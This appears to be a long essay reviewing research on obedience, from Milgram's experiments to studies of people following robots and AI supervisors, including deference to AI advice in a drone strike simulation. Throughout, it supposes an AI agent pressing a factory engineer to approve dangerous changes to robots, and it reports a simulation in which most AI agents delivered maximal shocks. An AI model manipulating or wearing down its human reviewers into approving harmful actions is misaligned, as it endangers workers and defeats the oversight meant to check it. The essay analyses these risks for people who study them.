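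Russell also shows that Milgram deliberately designed his first official experiment to produce the most obedience he could get, adjusting the procedure through a series of pilots. Payment made people feel bound to do as they were told, and the small steps in voltage made each shock seem only slightly worse than the one before. Edward Jones, who reviewed Milgram's first article for a journal, called the experiment at best a triumph of social engineering. The 65% obedience rate comes from one carefully tuned situation, so it is not a valid estimate of how many employees would obey a harmful instruction.

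Another criticism comes from David Kaposi, a psychologist at The Open University, who used recordings of 140 sessions to account for everything the experimenter did. In *'Please continue'*, he reports that the polite first prod was by far the most common and almost always succeeded. Participants tended to leave when the experimenter tried to argue, and they quit as soon as they thought he was being rude. When the learner fell silent after one woman gave 405 volts, she asked whether he was all right. The experimenter said "Please continue", and she announced 420 volts.

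Critics see the failure of the fourth prod, the only plain order, as a problem for Milgram's theory of the agentic state, because a person who has become somebody else's instrument should respond best to a clear command. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from somebody in charge, such as a manager's "could you possibly", can sound like a command. They add that the fourth prod told participants they had no choice, which contradicted an earlier promise that they could withdraw whenever they liked.

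Both replies are sensible, but they make Milgram's theory harder to test. If a successful request is really an order, and a failed order is one that broke a promise, it is unclear what result would count against the theory. Direct evidence about responsibility is mixed. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a study in which obedient participants gave the experimenter only slightly more of the blame for the learner's suffering than they gave themselves. Those who refused held themselves mainly responsible. But participants were asked after the session, when they may already have begun to blame themselves.

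A simpler explanation for the power of a polite phrase is that people dread confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski describe an analysis that divided Milgram's versions by whether a participant who wanted to stop had to clash openly with the experimenter. Where a clash was necessary, an average of about 55% went to the end, compared with about 11% where it was not. This would explain why "Please continue" worked so well, because it gives people nothing to quarrel with. Once the experimenter becomes rude, the quarrel has already started, so walking out is easier.

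### Followers of a cause

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that Milgram's participants were helping with something they believed in. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), they argue that tyranny comes less from blind conformity than from identifying with authorities who present vicious acts as virtuous. In their account, which they call engaged followership, people do harm because they identify with the authority's cause and think it worthy. In Milgram's laboratory, that cause was science. The account easily explains the result of the fourth prod, because an experimenter who tells participants they have no choice is no longer treating them as helpers.

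The first evidence came from psychologists and students who read descriptions of Milgram's versions and judged how far a participant in each would identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions they rated higher for identification with the experimenter. Haslam and colleagues later restaged the experiment with professional actors as participants and found that those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner went further.

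Grzyb and Dolinski reply that the ratings contradict the theory. The experts judged that participants in the standard version would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet obedience in that version was among the highest. This is a fair point against a strict form of the theory, but one exception does not cancel a pattern across many versions. The greater weakness is that the raters were guessing, fifty years later, whom people they had never met had identified with.

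Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, varied the cause by telling some participants that a study would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science. They assumed that people respect neuroscience more. Everyone did the same task. Young (2024), in *Participants go further for 'hard' science studies*, explains that participants saw up to 30 photographs of groups of people and had to choose an insulting word for each. The first groups were easy to insult, such as members of the Ku Klux Klan, but the groups became steadily more innocent, ending with a family walking in a park. Participants could stop at any time.

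People went further for neuroscience in the first two experiments, but not in the third. The researchers suspect that the pandemic, then eight months old, had raised people's opinion of social science, and participants in the third experiment did rate the two fields as equally important. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result.

The larger problem is that nobody in these experiments hurt anyone. Choosing a rude word for a photograph of strangers is unpleasant, but the strangers will never know. Grzyb and Dolinski make the same objection to another online study that supporters of engaged followership cite, in which participants faced no moral dilemma and no real pressure from an authority.

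Evidence from situations with a victim is less favourable to the theory. Fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants in Hollander and Turowetz's interviews mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six people in the 91 interviews used the word "science" or "scientific". Many participants later told Milgram in a postal survey that they were glad to have helped. But by then they had heard what the study was really about, and pride in contributing to science may have been a comfortable way to remember it. Devotion to science also does not easily explain the results of the Polish experiment that presented the shocks as marketing research, unless its participants cared as much about marketing.

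Le and Caspar (2026), in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, avoided the problem of disbelief by using real shocks. They tested 70 people in pairs who took turns as agent and victim. The agent watched the victim's hand on a screen and heard, through headphones, 64 orders to give a mildly painful shock and 32 orders not to. To refuse, the agent only had to press another button. Afterwards Le and Caspar split the participants into two groups by how strongly they identified with the experimenter, and found no difference in how often the groups refused. Refusal was related to how responsible people felt and to their attitudes towards authority.

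Le and Caspar list several earlier experiments with real shocks that also failed to find the link. However, their own study could have missed a modest effect, because they chose a sample size to detect a very large one. Their questionnaire also asked mostly about ties to the experimenter, a postgraduate researcher whom participants had just met, while the theory is as much about the cause she represents. Grzyb and Dolinski complain that Haslam and Reicher treat loyalty to science and loyalty to the experimenter as one thing.

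Belief in a cause explains some participants' behaviour but probably not most of it. That may be because volunteers who answer an advertisement for an hour's paid work seldom do so out of commitment to a cause. Employees who joined a company for its mission might behave differently, but no experiment of this kind has tested them.

### A procedure that fell apart

Milgram's agentic state and engaged followership both assume that obedient participants were trying to do the job properly. Kaposi and his colleague David Sumeghy checked this against 136 complete recordings from four versions of the experiment close to the standard one, as Petrova (2026) describes in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*.

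For each shock, the participant was supposed to complete a sequence of five steps: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation whenever a participant skipped a step or did it in a way that made it useless. They found at least one violation in 48.4% of the sequences that obedient participants completed, and in 30.6% of those that other participants completed before refusing to continue. None of the obedient participants followed the procedure correctly throughout, while several of those who refused followed it correctly until they quit.

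Obedient participants broke other rules of the procedure but never left out the shock. Their most frequent violation was to read the next question while the learner was still screaming. He could hardly have heard it, so he was bound to answer wrongly and be shocked again. By then the session was no longer a memory test in any useful sense. The experimenter seldom corrected anyone or paused the session, and Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that his silence was a kind of coercion. The official rules no longer applied, but the experimenter still expected the shocks to continue.

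These findings fit badly with the idea that participants were devoted to science, since people who cared about the research would have tried to keep it intact. They also fit badly with Milgram's view that a person in the agentic state judges himself by how well he does his job, because these participants were doing theirs badly.

Some of the gap between the two groups may be due to when people stopped. Violations were rare early in the session and became common as the learner's protests grew louder, so people who stopped early had fewer occasions to make mistakes. The tapes also cannot show why someone talked over a scream. It might have been panic, or a way of not hearing it. But distraction by the noise doesn't fully explain the violations, because they stayed frequent after the learner went silent.

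### Predictions for an AI system in charge

These explanations lead to different expectations about the engineer who must approve an AI agent's changes to the factory robots.

If Milgram was right, an order alone can be enough to make an employee comply, provided she accepts the AI agent's place in the hierarchy. She would approve a dangerous change about as readily for a company that makes toys as for one that makes vaccines. Afterwards she would say that the decision belonged to the agent or to whoever put it in charge. She would comply much less if she were personally answerable for each approval.

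If engaged followership is right, a bare order from the agent will achieve little. The engineer would need to believe that the change serves something worthwhile and that the agent is really working towards it. The most committed staff would then be at greatest risk of complying, and they might approve the change willingly and later defend it as their own decision. They should comply less if they feel closer to the people on the factory floor than to the project, or if they suspect that the agent has aims of its own.

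Kaposi and Sumeghy's findings suggest that the agent could be dangerous just by sending the next request, without a forceful order or a cause to serve. The engineer raises a concern about the robots' arms, receives no real answer and finds the same request waiting. She begins to skip the test that should come before each approval, and nobody objects. If this account is right, her reviews should deteriorate well before she approves anything dangerous, and the company could see the decline in its records. Silence from a program may not affect her as the experimenter's silence affected the people in his laboratory, because she might take it for a fault and report it.

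The disbelief findings suggest a more ordinary risk, that she approves the change because she assumes the company would never have let a dangerous one reach her. This should happen most often when the agent has a good record and several other checks follow hers. Fear of confrontation should matter less with a machine than with a human experimenter, because she can reject a request on a screen without offending anybody. It would matter again if she had to explain each rejection to a manager who trusts the agent more than he trusts her.

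## When a robot or an AI supervisor gives the order

Several research groups have replaced Milgram's experimenter, or an employee's boss, with a machine and compared how often people obeyed it with how often they obeyed a person who gave similar instructions. People usually obeyed the machine less, though many still obeyed it. The exception is a Polish experiment with sham electric shocks, in which participants obeyed a robot as often as a professor, but it involved only 40 people and could easily have missed a real difference.

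### Shocks on a robot's orders

Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Doliński ran this experiment with Konrad Maj, a psychologist at the same university, using the shortened procedure that stops at 150 volts. Their 2023 paper, *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, compared 20 people instructed by a humanoid robot with 20 instructed by a professor. According to Science in Poland, the psychologists screened out people likely to know Milgram's work, and the robot strictly followed a pattern of behaviour they had designed.

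In each group, 18 of the 20 participants (90%) pressed all ten switches. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth. Maj told Science in Poland that, as far as the team knew, nobody had shown before that people would harm another person because a robot told them to. He added that participants continued as the robot told them to inflict more and more pain.

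The experiment supports both of those statements, but it is much weaker evidence that a robot has as much authority as a professor. The observed difference was zero. Each group's result has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 / 20, or 0.0045, so the difference has a variance of 0.009 and a standard error of about 0.095, the square root of 0.009. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 percentage points either side of zero. The data are therefore about as consistent with a robot getting noticeably less obedience than a professor as with it getting noticeably more.

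When so few people refuse, this formula gives an interval that is slightly too narrow, and methods better suited to small groups correct for this. Because 18 of 20 people obeyed the professor, a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test) would have detected a difference only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot. A fall from 90% to 60% would not have been statistically significant.

Obedience in both groups was also close to the maximum, as it was among the examiners Grzyb and Dolinski tested in 2025, so any difference between the authorities would be hard to detect. This experiment can't show whether a robot would get much less obedience than a professor at 300 volts, with the learner screaming.

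### Dull work under a robot

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), from the University of Manitoba in Canada, reports a conceptual replication of Milgram's work, meaning a test of his finding with a different procedure. The researchers replaced the shocks with a boring task, which allowed longer sessions without distressing anyone about a victim. People renamed computer files under the direction of either a human experimenter in a lab coat or a small robot called Jim.

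IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes the sessions. Jim was a Nao, a child-like humanoid robot with an unthreatening voice, and it sat on a desk. A person in the next room secretly controlled it, and a blinking light on its chest covered the pauses while that person chose a reply. The experimenters told participants that the engineering department was testing a robot "highly advanced in artificial intelligence". They also told them twice that they could quit at any time. A session ended after 80 minutes, or sooner if the participant objected five times despite being prodded to continue.

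When a human experimenter gave the orders, 86% of participants obeyed to the end, compared with 46% when the robot, Jim, gave them. Some people argued with the robot or tried to avoid the task, then went back to renaming files. Others thought its demands were a malfunction, or treated the people behind the robot as the real authority.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, extended this work to robots with different bodies and to one that participants knew was remote-controlled. About half the participants kept going under a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor its apparent autonomy had a detectable effect, and the researchers suspect its perceived authority matters more.

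The Polish psychologists later ran their own version with tedious work. In Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, 63% of participants obeyed a humanoid robot and 75% obeyed a human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. That would matter little to an AI agent that needs one approval, but it would hinder a plan that needs months of careful work from reluctant staff.

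| Study | What people had to do | Obeyed a person | Obeyed a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grzyb and colleagues | Give shocks up to 150 volts | 90% | 90% |
| Cormier and colleagues | Rename files for 80 minutes | 86% | 46% |
| Maj and colleagues | Tedious work | 75% | 63% |

The two Polish results may be consistent, because the shock experiment had a margin of 19 percentage points and would probably have missed a gap of 12. The Manitoba gap of 40 points is harder to reconcile with the shock experiment, unless the task or the robot made a difference.

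Renaming files is boring but harms nobody else. Participants who carried on were acting against their wishes but hardly against their values, so this is obedience only in a loose sense. The tedious-task experiments show that a robot can overcome somebody's wish to stop, but they don't test whether it can overcome a moral objection. Studies of unethical instructions at work come closer to testing that.

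### Unethical instructions from an AI supervisor

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 people in total. Participants received an unethical instruction from either a human or an AI supervisor, and they consistently followed it less when it came from the AI. The experiments averaged more than 400 people each, so they could detect much smaller differences than the Polish shock experiment.

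Lanz and colleagues propose perceived mind as the explanation, meaning how far people believe a machine can think, intend and feel. In the first experiment, perceived mind helped to explain why participants responded differently to the human and AI supervisors. But a human boss differs from a machine in many other ways that might have produced the same pattern. The second experiment therefore compared two AI supervisors that differed in how much mind they appeared to have, and the third did the same with two human supervisors. In the fourth, participants had a financial incentive and again resisted the AI more than the human.

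The gap also varied between people. Lanz and colleagues used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how an effect differs from one person to another, and found that age and a general tendency to comply without dissent mattered. A company could therefore be misled by testing a few confident senior engineers.

The incentive in the fourth experiment is valuable because people are bad at predicting how they would behave under pressure, as Milgram's surveys showed. Participants in a workplace study who only say what they would do may overestimate their resistance to any boss, and may find it especially easy to imagine defying a machine.

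Another set of experiments suggests that an AI supervisor has less influence than a human manager whatever it asks for, so employees who resist its unethical orders may not be judging those orders more strictly. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, asked people to imagine working for a company where a manager or an algorithm recommended a good deed, such as volunteering or giving money to a colleague in trouble. There were 1,642 participants across six main experiments and three pilots.

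In the first experiment, participants said how many hours a year they would volunteer for environmental work, received an email recommending 416 hours, and then answered again. The researchers measured compliance as the change in a person's answer divided by the change the supervisor recommended. Somebody who planned 16 hours and moved to 216 would score 0.5. The average was 0.67 for the human manager and 0.34 for the algorithm. The difference was barely statistically significant, but the later experiments found the same pattern with other good deeds.

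These were intentions in an imagined job, and volunteering is very different from injuring somebody. Still, if people are less likely to follow an AI supervisor's good advice as well as its bad instructions, moral resistance cannot be the only reason. An engineer who ignores an AI agent's dangerous request might also ignore its warning that a colleague's change is dangerous.

### Worry about being judged

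Xu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to evaluation apprehension, or worry about what others think of you. An employee who gives nothing to a colleague's sick child may worry about the manager's opinion but not expect an algorithm to look down on them. In one experiment, participants rated how much their supervisor would look down on them for performing poorly. The ratings averaged 4.25 for a human supervisor and 3.83 for an AI supervisor.

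That gap is modest. It accounted for only about a ninth of the difference in compliance in the same experiment and roughly two-fifths in a later one. Evaluation apprehension is therefore part of the explanation, but probably not the main part.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Xu and colleagues varied the stakes for 272 people. Some participants read that the supervisor would record everything they did, including a donation to disaster relief, in a personal evaluation report. The others read that the donation would not count. Compliance averaged 0.61 when the donation counted and 0.26 when it did not. When it counted, compliance was higher with the human supervisor (0.72) than with the AI (0.50). When it did not, the two did not differ significantly.

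An AI supervisor whose reports counted had far more influence than supervisors of either kind whose reports didn't mention the donation. Employers can easily create this condition by having the agent that requests approvals from an engineer also write her performance review. She then has reason to care about its assessment, even if she thinks it has no feelings to offend. The weak social pressure found in other experiments would therefore not reliably predict her behaviour.

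Low social pressure can also make people less honest. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (2022) reports three experiments in which people imagined noticing a billing error at a shop's checkout. They felt less guilt about keeping quiet when they faced an AI agent than when they faced a human cashier, and were less inclined to report the error. An engineer might find it easier to refuse an AI agent's harmful request, but might also feel less ashamed of approving a change she had not read.

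### How much mind people see in a machine

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether perceived mind explains compliance. Lanz and colleagues found that it helped to explain why people followed the AI less. Xu and colleagues measured it by asking about the supervisor's ability to think, plan and communicate, and to feel pain, pleasure and fear. Participants thought the human supervisor far more capable of feeling (5.75 against 3.06) but only slightly more capable of thinking and planning (5.98 against 5.41). Neither the gap in feeling nor perceived mind overall explained compliance. Of the specific abilities, only communication made a detectable contribution.

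That matters for language models because communication is what they do best. In the last experiment by Xu and colleagues, even a superficial change to the AI supervisor affected compliance. One version had a human first name and introduced itself in the first person, while the other had a technical-sounding name and was described in the third person. Compliance was 0.62 with the friendlier version, 0.42 with the other and 0.72 with a human supervisor. A few sentences of text therefore removed most of the machine's disadvantage, at least for a request to volunteer at a children's home.

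*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) reports that people blame an AI system more for a moral violation when they see more mind in it. In its first study, 180 people judged, as outsiders, scenarios based on real incidents, such as an AI system showing violent videos to children. If operators reason the same way about their own work, they would be more inclined to do what a talkative agent asked than what a plain one asked, and more inclined to think the result was the agent's fault.

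### Taking a machine's advice

Deferring to advice is different from obeying an order. Someone who defers has changed their mind about what is true or best, so they no longer see a conflict with their own values. This matters because the most alarming results with machines are mainly about deference.

In one experiment, a robot guided people out of a building during a mock fire. EMS1's *study participants trust malfunctioning robot during mock fire* reports that they followed it even after it had proved unreliable. According to Science in Poland, most people went along even when the robot chose a dark room with no visible exit. The researchers thought the robot had become an "authority figure" under the pressure of an emergency. But the participants were relying on the robot to get them to safety, and it did not ask them to hurt anyone else.

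Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied deference when the imagined stakes were other people's lives. Before a simulated drone mission, the researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images, one at a time for 0.65 seconds each, and each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

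A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it introduced itself, it had said it could make mistakes and stressed that the decision belonged to the participant. The participant chose again, then decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw, and never learned who had been right.

In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but when the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8% of the time, slightly better than chance. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed their identification in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. In both experiments, they also reversed most of their decisions about whether to fire.

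The participants took killing seriously. Those who had first identified a target as civilian were less willing to change their answer than those who had first identified an enemy. They were also unsure of what they had seen, with average confidence of about 55 out of 100, and the least sure were the most likely to switch. Asking a colleague would be sensible when that unsure, but they gave too much weight to one whose reliability they could not check.

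Holbrook and colleagues attribute the reversals at least partly to perceived competence, because participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. In the second experiment, participants also judged the robot better at the task than themselves. Perceived competence fits the results better than deference to authority does, but participants gave their ratings after the mission, when those who had reversed several decisions on the robot's advice had a motive to think it intelligent.

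These results cast doubt on a safeguard that Maj suggested to Science in Poland, having robots warn people that robots can be wrong. Holbrook's robot gave such a warning, and people still followed the robot most of the time. Holbrook and colleagues instead suggest making people deliberate before they see an AI system's recommendation, or showing the recommendation only on request. Deliberation would have to involve more than recording a first answer, since participants in the drone study recorded one and then abandoned it.

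Formal authority may even make a robot's advice less persuasive. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes an experiment in which a robot called Pepper helped 32 volunteers with simple tasks such as memorising a sequence. Pepper was more persuasive when it acted as a peer than when it had authority over them. Rea, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* that people may ignore a robot's requests if it has no apparent authority. Both can be true, because people may welcome help from an equal when they want the right answer, but they need a reason to give way when they would rather do something else.

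### When the machine gives reasons

The robots in the shock, renaming and drone experiments followed scripts or had a hidden human controller. A language model can answer each objection as it arises. An engineer who says a change will injure someone may get a calm, well-informed explanation of why the risk is acceptable, and another if she rejects the first.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much giving reasons adds to an AI's influence. In the experiment, 165 people in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. Another group answered on a video call with six actors who, on 12 of the dilemmas, unanimously chose an answer that most people would reject. The remaining groups heard an "AI" give the same kind of answer, either without justification or with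 a sentence or two of it from moral philosophy. A hidden assistant played the AI's voice from recordings.

On the researchers' index, a lower score means more conformity. Participants scored 1.12 with actors, 1.23 with an AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with an AI that gave only answers. An AI that gave brief reasons therefore had nearly as much influence as a unanimous group of people. The recordings could not reply, so a real language model might be more persuasive, although a longer argument also gives people more chances to notice a flaw.

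Participants in this experiment only gave opinions about imaginary cases, and changing an opinion about a runaway trolley is much easier than injuring a colleague. People may also conform to machines differently from how they conform to other people. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, tested 354 people and found that those who felt more socially excluded conformed less to an AI system's opinions, but no less to other people's. If isolation makes people less receptive to machines, an AI agent could not count on persuading the most isolated staff.

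Other recent work has tested whether language models themselves obey. CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* describes a simulation of Milgram's experiment in which 79% of AI agents went to 450 volts. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), people were much more likely than machines to refuse when asked to cheat fully. These results provide little evidence about how staff respond to an AI boss, but they are a reason not to replace the engineer who approves changes with a second AI system.

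### Why the results differ

Chance and a ceiling effect probably explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. The only experiment in which people obeyed a robot as much as a human had 20 people per group and almost no refusals, so it could have missed a difference. The rest of the disagreement has several possible causes, some better supported than others.

The robot's body seems to matter least. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect of it on obedience, and Holbrook and colleagues found that people changed no more decisions with a life-sized robot in the room than with the same robot on a screen. In Holbrook and colleagues' online experiment, participants changed 65.1% of the identifications the machine disputed when it showed its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9% when it was a talking humanoid. However, they cite an earlier experiment in which people more readily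 threw books in the trash when the robot asking them was physically present. Still, for most office work, a company should not assume that staff are safe from undue influence because the agent communicates only through text.

Participants in the shock experiment may also have been obeying the psychologists through the robot, which is harder to rule out. They had volunteered for psychologists' research and could reasonably assume that the psychologists wanted them to do as the robot said. Milgram's version with recorded instructions suggests that a relayed order keeps much of its force, though not all. An experimenter could separate the robot's authority from the researchers' by walking in and saying "stop" while the robot kept telling the participant to continue.

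Staff would normally assume that an AI agent at work acts for the company, so that test would rarely arise. If so, the workplace has much the same ambiguity as the laboratory, and the relevant obedience is to a robot that seems to act for someone else. The company could reduce this obedience by stating in advance that the agent's instructions never carry management's authority on safety matters.

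The tasks also differ. A shortened shock session moves in small steps. Renaming files goes on for 80 minutes, which gives participants time to wonder why a toy-like robot should decide when they stop. An unethical instruction at work may come all at once and be obviously wrong. This would help explain why Lanz and colleagues found resistance where the Polish shock experiment found none. It also suggests that the engineer would find it harder to refuse a series of slightly unsafe changes than a single dangerous one.

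Finally, the machines differed in how capable they seemed. Some of the people under Jim thought the robot was broken, so they had a good reason to ignore it. An agent that has written most of a company's software for a year will seldom seem broken. Holbrook's results suggest that greater apparent competence would increase deference more than obedience. The engineer who sees that a change keeps the robots' arms moving near people might decide that the agent has allowed for something she has missed, perhaps another sensor that stops the arms in time. She could then approve the change without going against her judgement, because she would not believe that anyone will get hurt.

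## Passing on orders and sharing responsibility with a machine

The engineer who approves an AI agent's change to the factory robots stands between the agent that devised the harmful act and the robots that injure people. People in such a middle position tend to obey more than people who do the harm directly, and they feel less responsible than people who choose it. It is much harder to establish whether they obey more because they feel less responsible.

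### Helping while someone else gives the shock

In one version of Milgram's experiment, the participant only read out the word pairs, while an actor posing as a fellow teacher gave the shocks. Of 40 participants, 37 (92.5%) stayed to the end. In Milgram's second version, which Haslam and colleagues use as their baseline, 25 of 40 (62.5%) did. The difference is 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 13 to 47), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

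Sitting beside an actor who posed as a colleague and gave every shock may explain some of the increase. But when Milgram had two fellow teachers urge participants on, only 72.5% went to the end, so the lighter task probably mattered too, though no other version tested it.

Reading out words is also different from passing on an order. Kilham and Mann (1974) studied a role closer to the engineer's. They compared participants who transmitted the order to give a shock with participants who carried it out, and found that the transmitters obeyed more.

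Milgram's agentic state does not explain this difference by itself, because it should relieve the person who presses the switch of responsibility just as much as the person who passes on the order. Distance from the act must also have an effect, possibly by weakening the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing one's own actions and their results.

### Measuring the sense of agency

Most people know which answer sounds decent when asked how much they felt in control, so Emilie Caspar, who studies obedience with brain recordings and real shocks, also uses an indirect measure called intentional binding. A participant presses a key, hears a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they chose to move than when a magnetic pulse to the brain made their finger move. Researchers therefore interpret a shorter estimate as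 a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

That interpretation is disputable. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) argue that time estimates are less biased than ratings by people's wish to look good, but they acknowledge that the effect may depend on moving one's own hand and directly causing the result. They also report that findings conflict on whether binding strengthens or weakens with longer delays, and that an earlier experiment found no binding in either leaders or followers when one person's action triggered another's.

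If intentional binding mainly reflects control over a movement, it reveals little about whether somebody feels responsible for an injury. A manager who orders a dismissal by telephone moves no more than a bystander does, but may still feel responsible for it. The time estimates are better evidence of felt control than of felt responsibility. The ratings measure felt responsibility more directly, though they are less trustworthy.

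### Commanders, agents and victims

In their first experiment, Caspar and colleagues tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the commander watched while the agent decided on each of 60 trials whether to give the victim a real, painful shock, and the agent earned €0.05 for each shock. In the other, the commander stood beside the agent and ordered her to give a shock or not, and both earned the money.

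Agents estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders, which suggests that orders weakened their sense of agency. The commanders showed no corresponding gain, with estimates averaging 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched.

The responsibility ratings differed from the time estimates. Participants rated themselves 89% responsible as free agents, 81.5% as commanders and 41% as agents under orders. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders reported the responsibility they knew they ought to feel. But the commanders may have felt as responsible as they said, and their time estimates may have been long only because someone else pressed the key.

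A second experiment, with 33 women, tested this by having commanders send their orders from a keyboard and estimate the delay after their own keypress. Their estimates were still no shorter when the agent had to obey than when she could ignore the order. Moving a hand therefore did not restore the commander's sense of agency, although the delays she judged were longer and more variable than those the agent judged.

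In another condition of this experiment, the commander chose an order, but a computer showed the agent an instruction that matched that choice only by chance, and both women knew this. The commanders' ratings of their own responsibility fell from 90% to 64%, but the agents' ratings barely changed, at 36% compared with 37% when the order was certainly the commander's. An engineer might therefore feel no more responsible for following an instruction that no person chose than for following a person's order, although the agents in this experiment still had a human commander in the room.

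The women's behaviour did not follow the same pattern as their ratings. In the first experiment they gave slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 of 60) than as free agents (29.2). In the second they gave fewer as commanders (31.3) than as free agents (36.3). The main change was in how they acted as free agents. Caspar and colleagues speculate that this happened because the victim in the second experiment could not tell whether the agent or the commander had decided on a shock, so agents could let the commander take the blame. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but it is plausible. If it is right, the fear of being found out restrained people more than any sense of authorship did.

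These experiments reveal little about refusal under orders, because the instructions required agents always to obey when the commander was in charge. Participants also knew they would all take a turn as the victim, which may have made the shocks seem fair.

### Intermediaries and a robot that carries out the order

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) studied the position between giving an order and carrying it out. They tested 40 people in a brain scanner and another 48 while recording electrical activity from the scalp. In one condition, a commander decided on each of 60 trials whether to order a real shock, and a member of the research team pressed the button. In another, an intermediary passed the experimenter's order on to that team member. In the third, a commander's orders went to a simple robot that pressed the button. Participants earned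 €0.05 for every shock in all three conditions and could watch the victim's hand twitch on a screen.

The table combines the responsibility ratings from the 2018 and 2022 experiments. Where it gives two figures, they come from separate groups of participants.

| Position | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Free agent who presses the button | 89% and 83% |
| Commander of a person who must obey (2018) | 81.5% and 90% |
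| Commander of a person (2022) | 81% and 76% |
| Commander of a robot (2022) | 82% and 86% |
| Intermediary who passes an order to a person (2022) | 56% and 56% |
| Agent who follows a commander's order (2018) | 41% and 37% |

Intermediaries rated themselves 20 to 30 points less responsible than commanders, although both pressed the same kind of button and saw the same hand twitch. Their time estimates, which were used to measure intentional binding, did not differ, and a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence of no difference. Whatever intentional binding measures, it did not reflect the gap in how responsible people felt.

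In the scanner study, intermediaries passed on 82% of the experimenter's orders to give a shock, whereas commanders, who chose freely, ordered a shock on about 40% of trials. Most intermediaries therefore did harm more readily on request than commanders did by choice. The totals were similar, at about 25 shocks for intermediaries and 24 for commanders in 60 trials, because the experimenter asked intermediaries for a shock on only 30 trials. The difference in rates reflects the order as well as the position, since nobody ordered the commanders to do anything.

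Intermediaries could easily refuse by pressing the other button. Ten of the 40 people in the scanner study and ten of the 48 in the other study refused to pass on at least some shocks. About seven in ten never deliberately disobeyed. The shocks were mild and the victim had agreed to them, so these proportions would probably change if the victim risked serious injury.

Having a robot instead of a person give the shocks had only a limited effect on commanders. Caspar and colleagues reasoned that commanders can shift some responsibility onto a person who acts for them, but not onto a simple machine. Commanders felt more responsible with the robot in one study (86% against 76%), but not in the other (82% against 81%). In the study where they felt more responsible, their early brain response to the victim's pain was also stronger when the robot gave the shock, though two later responses did not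 clearly differ. Yet commanders in that study ordered almost exactly as many shocks through the robot (22.6 of 60) as through a person (22.5).

An engineer at the factory would receive an instruction from an AI agent and pass it to robots to carry out. None of these experiments tested that arrangement. In a smaller third study, people passed orders to a robot, but the orders came from a human experimenter. Getting the instruction from an AI agent might reduce the engineer's feeling of responsibility, but the robot results suggest that having robots carry it out would not.

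### Asking a machine to cheat

An AI agent's instructions also come from a person, such as a manager who tells it to raise output and does not ask how. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Nils Köbis and colleagues, examines what people in that position ask for and how often other people agree to do it. The research included 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

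Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it. Among those who used the program, the share who were honest depended heavily on how they instructed it.

| Who reported the rolls, and how | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program, using a rule the participant set for each number | About 75% |
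| A program trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A person who writes a rule must state the lie, such as reporting a two as a six, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. The results were almost the same whether participants had to use the program or could choose to.

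The vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more than whether a machine or a person receives it. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more from machines than from people. A later tax experiment found only a small difference, with participants wanting machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and people to declare 85.0%.

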